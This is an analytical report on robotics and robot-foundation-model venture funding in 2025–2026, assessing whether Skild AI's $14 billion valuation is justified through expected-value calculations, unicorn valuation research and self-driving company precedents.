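Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, raised $16 billion in February, and the weapons maker Anduril raised $5 billion. The two rounds make up 44% of Crunchbase's $47.4 billion. Neither company sells anything like a general robot model, so the total is a poor measure of investors' interest in one. Waymo's round distorts the Mergermarket figure even more. It made up most of the record $24.2 billion, according to ION Analytics, and without it only $8.2 billion remains for the continent.

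Small categories show the same pattern. Construction robotics companies raised about $1.6 billion by late October, four times as much as in all of 2025, but the number of rounds rose only from 28 to 30, according to Crunchbase data in Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*. Bedrock Robotics raised $870 million of that in two rounds.

The Chinese figures are harder to reconcile. In Crunchbase's robotics count, China ranks first with $13.2 billion, followed by the United States with $12.1 billion and Germany with $1.7 billion. These figures evidently cover the first nine months of 2026, because they add up to $27 billion and Crunchbase counted only $9.9 billion in the third quarter. For the same nine months, ITJuzi, a Chinese data provider, counted 126.8 billion yuan (roughly $19 billion) in embodied AI funding. That is more than 40% higher than Crunchbase's figure for China,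 even though embodied AI should be a smaller category than robotics.

Crunchbase may miss Chinese deals made in yuan. Chinese startups also often announce only that they have raised "hundreds of millions", so the amount listed in each database is a guess. Errors in the Chinese figures alone could put any worldwide total off by several billion dollars.

### How much went to robot foundation models?

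No public count covers funding for robot foundation models alone. The closest is PitchBook's category of AI autonomy platforms, which raised $2.5 billion in 59 deals in 2025. That total includes Physical Intelligence's $600 million and probably Skild's $500 million Series B. If so, the two companies raised 44% of the money, and the other 57 deals averaged about $25 million.

The known rounds give a minimum for 2026. Skild, Physical Intelligence, Generalist and Rhoda AI, another American developer, raised $3.3 billion in the first half of the year, and Skild's round made up two fifths of that. The $3.3 billion is more than PitchBook's whole category received in 2025. It is 7% of Crunchbase's physical AI total and about 18% of its robotics total.

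The true amount is higher because the sum leaves out Chinese developers and the money that humanoid makers such as Figure spend on training models. Yicai found that funding in China was concentrated in models, training-data collection and the ability to deliver products. If a third of the $13.8 billion ITJuzi counted went to models, which is only a guess, worldwide funding for models would be about $8 billion for the half-year. Robot foundation models are therefore probably a substantial part of the boom, but well under half of it.

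Some of the largest recent American rounds went to companies that automate particular jobs. Bedrock automates construction equipment, and Path Robotics, which raised $300 million in November, makes welding robots. Their investors could do well even if no company ever builds a general robot model.

### Robotics and the wider venture boom

American companies across all sectors raised $412.7 billion in venture funding in the first half of 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to Axios (2026). Rounds of $100 million or more accounted for over 81% of that total. Robotics funding might have grown simply because investors had more money to invest.

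Robotics received 5.5% of all venture money in 2025, up from 3.5% in 2024, according to PitchBook. But most of the gain came from April to June, when several large late-stage rounds raised the share to 10.4%. In the other nine months it was only about 4%.

Crunchbase's figures allow a similar calculation for 2026. Startups of all kinds raised $440 billion in 2025 and $510 billion in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). On the narrower count, robotics' share of the total rose from about 3.2% to 3.7%. If it had stayed at 3.2%, robotics companies would have raised about $16 billion in the half-year instead of $18.8 billion. By this measure, more than three quarters of the increase in robotics funding over an average half of 2025 came from the general boom in startup funding.

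However, two companies produced much of that boom. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion, or 43% of all startup funding in the half-year. Robotics received 6.4% of the remaining $293 billion. Its share of the remainder could have been that high in 2025 only if the two AI labs had raised half of all venture money that year, but TechRound reports that AI companies of every kind together received about half. Robotics therefore gained ground on other startups, but most of the gain doesn't show in its share of total funding because the two labs' rounds were so large.

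Third-quarter figures point the same way. Robotics companies raised $9.9 billion, more than double the $4.3 billion of a year earlier and slightly above the quarterly average for the first half of 2026. Venture funding in general seems to have dropped. AlleyWatch's *The September 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) counts $27.9 billion for American startups in September, up 54% from August. The monthly average in the first half was $69 billion. Part of the drop may not be real, because the two figures come from different counts and databases keep adding deals after a period ends. Crunchbase's total for 2025, for example, grew from $425 billion in an early count to $440 billion by July 2026. But late additions are unlikely to explain a fall of more than half.

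### Warnings of a bubble

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned in November 2025 that a bubble could form in humanoid robots. But in the next half-year, funding for Chinese embodied AI was five times as high as a year earlier. Some of the money came from the state. A national AI fund bought into Galbot and Deep Robotics, and local government funds backed at least a dozen companies. Yicai counted 19 new Chinese companies worth more than 10 billion yuan in 2026, up from three the year before.

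In July the adviser Liu Yinghang told Yicai that "the bubble will only get bigger" as valuations rose. Keay reports that Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, gave a similar warning about defence technology, although investors valued Anduril at $61 billion. Schimpf's warning matters more for the broad funding totals than for Skild, because so much of that money goes to defence. F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026) finds that defence robotics investment in the Americas, Europe and Israel grew sixfold in two years.

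Other figures support the warnings. About 75 robotics companies that raised money in the past three years are worth more than $1 billion, and 45 of them first reached that valuation in 2026. Demand for robots has grown far more slowly than funding. Orders at the Japanese manufacturer FANUC rose 12.6% in the third quarter, while venture funding for robotics rose 130%. Robot installations in Europe fell. These orders and installations are mostly for conventional factory robots, though, and investors are paying for machines that could do jobs a conventional robot can't.

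Investors had also recovered very little of their money. PitchBook recorded 21 exits (listings or sales of robotics companies) in 2025, worth $157 million in total, while investors put in 176 times as much. Listings such as Unitree's have since improved recoveries, but they also led other investors to count on a listing.

In China that expectation has weakened, and funding has fallen with it. Embodied AI companies there raised 33.3 billion yuan in the third quarter, 29% below the quarterly average for the first half, according to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Financing Momentum Cools in Second Half* (2026). Wang Han, a partner at Laurel Ventures, said that in the first half the firm constantly worried about missing the industry's growth, and founders priced their companies to match the leaders. The firm stopped worrying when it concluded that regulators would approve fewer listings than it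 had hoped.

ITJuzi counted 185 deals in the third quarter, up from an average of 161 a quarter in the first half, while the average deal shrank from 290 million yuan to 180 million. These figures contradict Miao Tianyi, a partner at another investment firm, who thinks that money is moving from many companies to a few strong ones. Large rounds have since become even rarer. Only two of the 70 rounds between the start of October and mid-November raised more than a billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Investment Cools in Fourth Quarter* (2026), compared with 25 of 322 in the first half.

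HongShan, formerly Sequoia's Chinese arm, joined 20 rounds in the first half, an average of ten a quarter, and slowed only modestly to eight in the third quarter. It then backed no embodied AI company between October and mid-November.

The most worrying part of the Chinese slowdown for Skild is that it has reportedly hit companies that develop only models. Industry insiders told Yicai Global that these companies are losing their edge because their models are slow at handling objects and often fail at work that requires force and touch. Makers of sensors and robot hands still raise money easily, according to Liu Wuyue, who founded a sensor company and so has an interest in saying this.

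Investors elsewhere were still backing robot models in late November. Genesis AI, which is based in Paris and California and also builds its own robot, raised $500 million that month at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Physical Intelligence, which sells only models, was still negotiating at a valuation of about $20 billion.

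## What would have to happen for $14 billion to be a fair price?

Skild AI's January investors may lose their money, and even if they don't, they will probably wait years to get it back. To make up for that, the company has to become worth far more than $14 billion if it succeeds. An expected-value calculation shows roughly how much more:

price today = p × V × (1 − d) / (1 + r)^T

Here p is the chance that Skild succeeds, and V is what the company would be worth if it does. T is the number of years until investors can sell, and r is the yearly return they require. The dilution, d, is the fraction of their stake they lose as Skild issues new shares to later investors and employees. In the formula, the shares are worth nothing if Skild fails.

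Seven years is a plausible wait. A lawyer who works with private equity firms told Vidal and Gupta (2026) of S&P Global that the firms want to see a way to sell within five to ten years. A return of 12% a year is slightly more than American shares have earned over the long run. Dilution of 30% may be too low, since two funding rounds in 18 months reduced the stake of Skild's Series A shareholders by a fifth.

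At 12% a year, each dollar invested has to grow to $2.21 in seven years, while the investors' stake will shrink to 70% of its original size. So even if success were certain, Skild would have to be worth $44 billion by January 2033 ($14 billion × 2.21 / 0.7). To account for the risk of failure, we have to divide the $44 billion by the probability of success.

| Chance of success | Value needed | Yearly revenue needed, at ten times revenue | Yearly growth from $100 million |
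|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $88 billion | $8.8 billion | 90% |
| 20% | $221 billion | $22 billion | 116% |
| 10% | $442 billion | $44 billion | 139% |

The growth rates are based on seven full years of growth from the $100 million run-rate that The Next Web reported in September 2026. January 2033 is only six years and four months after that report, so the 20% case would require growth of about 135% a year. Ten times revenue is a high price for a company with billions in sales. At the 2.4 times revenue that SoftBank agreed to pay for ABB's robotics business, Skild would need $92 billion in annual revenue in the 20% case.

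A longer wait raises the value needed but lowers the annual growth rate required. With ten years instead of seven, the 20% case requires a value of $311 billion and growth of 78% a year.

Google once grew this fast, with revenue rising from $86 million in 2001 to $21.8 billion in 2008, an average of about 120% a year. But Google's users already owned computers, and each additional user cost it very little. Skild's software goes into machines that someone must build, install and make safe. Skild's president, Abhinav Gupta, told Tutova that companies have to deploy robots one by one, which is "a very slow process".

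This calculation can easily count the risk of failure twice. Venture investors often judge a deal by a hurdle rate, a target return far above 12%, because they know that many of their companies will fail. At a hurdle rate of 40% and the same dilution, Skild would have to be worth $211 billion after seven years, with no separate allowance for failure. This is close to the $221 billion in the 20% case because the higher rate already implies a 21% chance of success ((1.12 / 1.40)⁷). Dividing the $211 billion by 20% would count the risk again and raise the required value to more than $1 trillion.

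### Is there enough demand for robots?

Revenue of $22 billion a year would exceed what the world now spends on industrial robots, which the International Federation of Robotics puts at a record $16.7 billion a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025 and will install 806,000 in 2029, according to a forecast in the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At the present average of about $30,000 each, the 2029 installations would be worth $24 billion, most of it for hardware. To earn $22 billion a year from the five million robots already in factories, Skild would have to collect $4,400 a year from each.

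Skild therefore needs robots to take on work that they can't do today. Forecasts for humanoids are one indication of how soon that might happen, although Skild also supplies models for robotic arms and for wheeled and four-legged robots.

Goldman Sachs (2024) forecast a humanoid robot market of $38 billion in 2035, up from its earlier forecast of $6 billion, with 1.4 million robots sold that year. *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026), from the research firm Interact Analysis, is more cautious. It predicts sales of just over 700,000 robots in 2035 and expects commercial demand to take off in 2032. Even this depends on breakthroughs in the AI that controls the robots. Morgan Stanley expects China alone to reach $15 billion by 2030, according to an article published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). That is five years before Interact Analysis expects the whole market to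 reach that size, so at least one of these two forecasts must be badly wrong.

The trillion-dollar figures refer to much later dates. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) estimated a market of $5 trillion by 2050, and a year later the bank's forecast was $7.5 trillion, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects three billion humanoids by 2060, about two billion of them in homes. Morgan Stanley had expected only 80 million in homes by 2050. Ten extra years can hardly explain a gap that large, so such distant forecasts are weak support for a price. Morgan Stanley's 2025 report also predicted slow adoption until the mid-2030s. If that is right, Skild's seven years end just before the market starts to grow quickly.

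Forecasts have not always risen with robotics funding. Goldman Sachs' *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026) forecasts that Korean suppliers will have a 30% share of production in 2035, or 412,000 robots. That implies total production of about 1.4 million, the same as the bank's forecast two years earlier.

Model developers would receive only part of this money. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) estimates that the whole self-driving vehicle sector will have revenue of about $2 trillion in 2035, with AI accounting for $300 billion, or 15%. At the same share, a $38 billion humanoid market would provide $5.7 billion for all model developers combined. For Skild to earn $22 billion from a quarter of the market for robot models, customers would have to spend about $590 billion a year on robots and related services.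 The 15% may be too low for robots, because cars are expensive and people would buy many of them without self-driving. But even at 40%, total spending would have to be about $220 billion a year.

Lightspeed measures the opportunity by the cost of labour, which makes it look far larger. If each robot saves $120,000 a year by working two shifts and Skild keeps a tenth of that, it would need 1.8 million robots, which would do the work of about 3.7 million people. That is a tiny part of the world's workforce, so there is enough work for the robots. The pace is harder to believe, because Skild's software runs on several hundred robots today and that number would have to more than triple every year for seven years.

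### Why a high price doesn't require a confident buyer

The calculation assumes that investors lose everything if Skild fails, but their repayment rights offer some protection. If Skild has an 80% chance of failure and investors recover their full investment in half of those cases, the expected repayment, discounted over seven years, is worth 18 cents per dollar invested. That lowers the value Skild would need in the 20% of cases where it succeeds from $221 billion to about $181 billion.

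The most optimistic buyers have the most influence on the price. Suppose 20 firms value Skild at between $4 billion and $16 billion, with an average of $9 billion. If three of them value it at $14 billion or more and can provide $1.4 billion between them, the round goes ahead at $14 billion.

Venture capitalists know about this problem. In a survey cited by Gornall and Strebulaev, 91% said that unicorns were overvalued, presumably including some who owned shares in one.

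A small stake can also make sense at a price that would be too high for the whole company. A $5 billion fund that puts $50 million into Skild risks 1% of its money. If Skild reaches $221 billion, the stake becomes worth about $550 million after dilution. The fund may also be able to buy more in the next round, after seeing whether the robots work. This makes the first investment partly an option on a large market, and the formula leaves out the value of being able to decide later.

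This explains why the smaller investors took part better than it explains why SoftBank did. SoftBank led the round and probably put in hundreds of millions of dollars, so it also had to decide how much it could afford to lose.

### How much do the share terms add?

Gornall and Strebulaev, who found the reported valuations of 135 unicorns 48% too high on average, used a method similar to the one traders use to value stock options:

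1. They read each company's certificate of incorporation to find out what each class of share would receive in a sale or a stock-market listing.
2. They assumed that the newest investors had paid a fair price for their own shares, including any special rights.
3. They modelled the company's future value as a random path with large swings, ending in a sale or listing after four years on average. The more a company was worth at that point, the likelier a listing was.
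4. They worked out the payment to each class at every possible ending. Then they looked for the company value today at which the newest investors' average payment, discounted to the present, equalled what those investors had paid.

By this method, almost half of the companies, 65 of the 135, were worth less than $1 billion and so weren't really unicorns.

The payments company Square shows how large the difference can be. In October 2014 it sold shares at $15.46, which gave it a reported valuation of $6 billion. It gave the buyers a right to be repaid before everyone else and promised them a 20% gain if it listed. Gornall and Strebulaev valued the whole company at $2.2 billion. Thirteen months later Square listed at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before counting the money raised in the listing, and it had to give those investors another $93 million in shares to keep its promise.

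Skild's investors have only ordinary repayment rights. The working paper gives a typical example with similar terms, in which a company sells a tenth of its shares at a $1 billion valuation and its investors' repayment rights total 15% of that valuation. That company is really worth $771 million, or about 77% of its valuation. Skild also sold about a tenth of its shares, and its repayment rights total nearly 16% of its valuation. If it was also worth 77% of its valuation, it was worth about $10.8 billion in January.

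With $10.8 billion in the formula, the 20% case requires a future value of $171 billion. This is an alternative to the $181 billion calculated above, because both figures allow for the same repayment rights. The two methods differ a lot, so their similar answers are reassuring. An employee's ordinary share, which has no repayment rights, would be worth about $51 instead of the headline $64.95.

These estimates depend on assumptions about how much company values fluctuate and how companies are eventually sold. When Gornall and Strebulaev varied these assumptions, the median overvaluation, originally 37%, ranged from 23% to 48%. Their original model also assumed that later rounds would leave existing investors no better or worse off. *A Valuation Model of Venture Capital-Backed Companies with Multiple Financing Rounds* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2021) dropped this assumption and applied a new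 model to 19,000 companies. In that model, later rounds made special privileges much less valuable but barely changed the value of most shares, so the estimate for Skild probably wouldn't change much.

A high valuation based on generous terms for investors can be a bad sign for a company. Among the 44 unicorns that had been sold, gone public or closed by August 2017, the worst-performing fifth had been overvalued by an average of 79%, compared with 43% for the best-performing fifth. Struggling companies may offer investors better terms to avoid a lower headline price, though Skild doesn't seem to have done this. But the method used to calculate overvaluation assumes that investors judged the company correctly, so it can't show whether they were too optimistic about robots.

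### The odds in self-driving cars

Nobody can measure Skild's chance of success, but self-driving cars are a useful precedent. Investors paid billions for companies that had impressive demonstrations, a trained model and very little revenue.

Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, was valued at about $7 billion in 2020 and closed in October 2022. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, was valued at about $30 billion in early 2021. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, after investing more than $10 billion since 2016, according to Shepardson and Eckert in *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* puts Cruise's operating losses over that period at more than $10 billion and its revenue at less than $500 million. Mathews (2024) noted in *With General Motors pulling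 the plug on Cruise* that GM's exit left Tesla as the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis.

Alphabet's Waymo is the one clear success, and even its valuation depends on a great deal of expected growth. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). WardsAuto reports that Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025 and was selling 400,000 a week in six American metropolitan areas by the time of the round. If the average fare is $20, that weekly rate comes to about $416 million a year, and investors valued the company at around 300 times revenue.

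If Skild's chances were also one in three, it would have to be worth $133 billion in 2033 to justify its January price. That is slightly more than Waymo's valuation. So $14 billion is roughly fair if Skild has about a one in three chance of reaching a valuation like Waymo's by 2033.

Three well-known companies are a poor basis for estimating odds, though. A fuller list would include smaller developers that closed or sold cheaply, and others still trying, such as Nuro and Wayve. Waymo's valuation is also less certain than it looks. Alphabet was to provide $13 billion of the $16 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). If so, outside investors bought only about 2.4% of the company.

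The clearest lesson for Skild's investors is that they could be right about robots and still lose money if the business develops too slowly. GM had planned to earn $50 billion from Cruise by 2030, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Goldman Sachs now expects the whole American robotaxi market to be worth $19 billion in that year. GM was right that robotaxis would become a business, but it lost its money because that business developed too slowly for it to keep paying.

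Robot developers have it easier than robotaxi developers in some respects, because they can earn money from imperfect models. A factory can use a robot that needs help several times a day if a worker is nearby, while a driverless robotaxi has to be extremely safe before it can carry its first passenger. Skild already reports a run-rate equal to at least a fifth of what Cruise earned in eight years.

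In other respects, Skild has a harder task than Waymo. Waymo needs only one skill, driving, and can use much of what it learns in one city in the next. Skild promises many skills on many machines, and a model that is good at pouring coffee may be no use for wiring a car. Waymo also runs the service itself and collects the whole fare, so it doesn't have to share revenue with a robot maker and an installer. It also had a rich parent company that could wait. Argo and Cruise lost their funding when their parent companies lost patience, and Skild has to persuade new investors every year or two.

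### What the backers expect, and the case against them

Skild's investors have described how big the company could become but said little about how likely that is. In July 2024, Lightspeed called robots "a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity" and wrote that Skild would become "one of the most valuable companies of the modern era" if it made intelligent robots as common as smartphones. Sequoia expected a general-purpose robot model to be a breakthrough on the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and thought Skild could build in the physical world what OpenAI had built in the digital one. Sequoia's partner met the founders on a Thursday and had agreed to work with them by the following Tuesday.

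Neither firm gave a probability, a date or a revenue forecast. Without those, such a vision can justify almost any price. If success would make Skild worth $2 trillion, a 2.2% chance of success would support a $14 billion valuation, while a 0.2% chance would support only $1.3 billion. Nobody knows enough about robots in 2033 to tell those two chances apart.

Gupta told Tutova in August 2026 that a "GPT moment" for robots would happen over the next 12 to 18 months, first in factories and warehouses, then in public places and finally in homes. SoftBank's finance chief admitted that nobody knows who will win. Investors in self-driving companies also seem to expect a few big winners. The lawyer quoted by Vidal and Gupta called self-driving a "winner takes most" field, in which the largest investments go to companies that can already earn revenue.

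*The Physical AI Gamble*, from the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, argues that the price makes sense only if investors believe Skild will dominate a robotics market that hardly exists yet. Suppose there is a 50% chance that general robot models work well enough by 2033 to create a large enough market, a 40% chance that Skild is then one of the leaders, and a 50% chance that the leaders can charge good prices even though chip companies and others give models away. Skild's overall chance of success is then 10%, and it would have to be worth $442 billion if it succeeded to justify the $14 billion price. These percentages are guesses, but none is especially pessimistic.

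Skild's supporters can reply that success isn't all or nothing. Perhaps Skild has a 10% chance of reaching $300 billion and a 25% chance of becoming a solid automation company worth $50 billion, and in the remaining cases someone buys its team and technology for $2.5 billion. The weighted average is about $44 billion, which is what the January price requires. At ten times revenue, a $50 billion company would need about $5 billion in revenue, which means growth of 75% a year. That is still very fast, but the investment could survive many more setbacks.

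This reply addresses the claim that Skild has to dominate, but more than two thirds of the average still comes from the 10% chance of $300 billion. A sceptic who puts that chance at 3% would get a fair price of about $7 billion.

A sceptic can also point out that Skild, Physical Intelligence and Figure have a combined valuation of about $65 billion. With the same return, wait and dilution, their combined value in 2033 has to average $204 billion across possible outcomes. If general-purpose robots have only an even chance of paying off by then, the three companies together have to be worth more than $400 billion if the robots do pay off. Investors can't all be right about their own company if one winner takes most of the market. And a large market may still produce little profit. CnTechPost reports that Morgan Stanley, despite its $7.5 trillion forecast, warned of excessive competition among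 humanoid makers in the near term and too many factories later.

Supporters can counter that analysts have underestimated robots before. Goldman Sachs raised its humanoid forecast more than sixfold in a single revision because AI had improved faster than it expected. Forecasts of robot sales may also miss much of what a good model would earn, since the model could make existing arms and warehouse machines more useful. Since January, Skild's revenue has apparently more than tripled, and S1 can attempt tasks that the company's earlier models couldn't.

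The strongest objection is that all this growth started from almost no revenue. Skild could triple $30 million in revenue by adding a few dozen customers, but to triple $3 billion it would need an industry ready to install robots by the hundred thousand. The forecasts for 2035 suggest that such an industry will only just be forming when the January investors want to sell. The $14 billion price therefore looks optimistic, though a buyer with a small stake who is willing to wait a long time could defend it.

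Skild's revenue over the next few years should show who is closer to the truth. If its run-rate grew at a steady 116% a year, it would reach $216 million in September 2027 and $1 billion in September 2029. It has to grow faster than that at first, because growth slows as companies get larger. Google's revenue increased fivefold in the first of its seven years and by 31% in the last.
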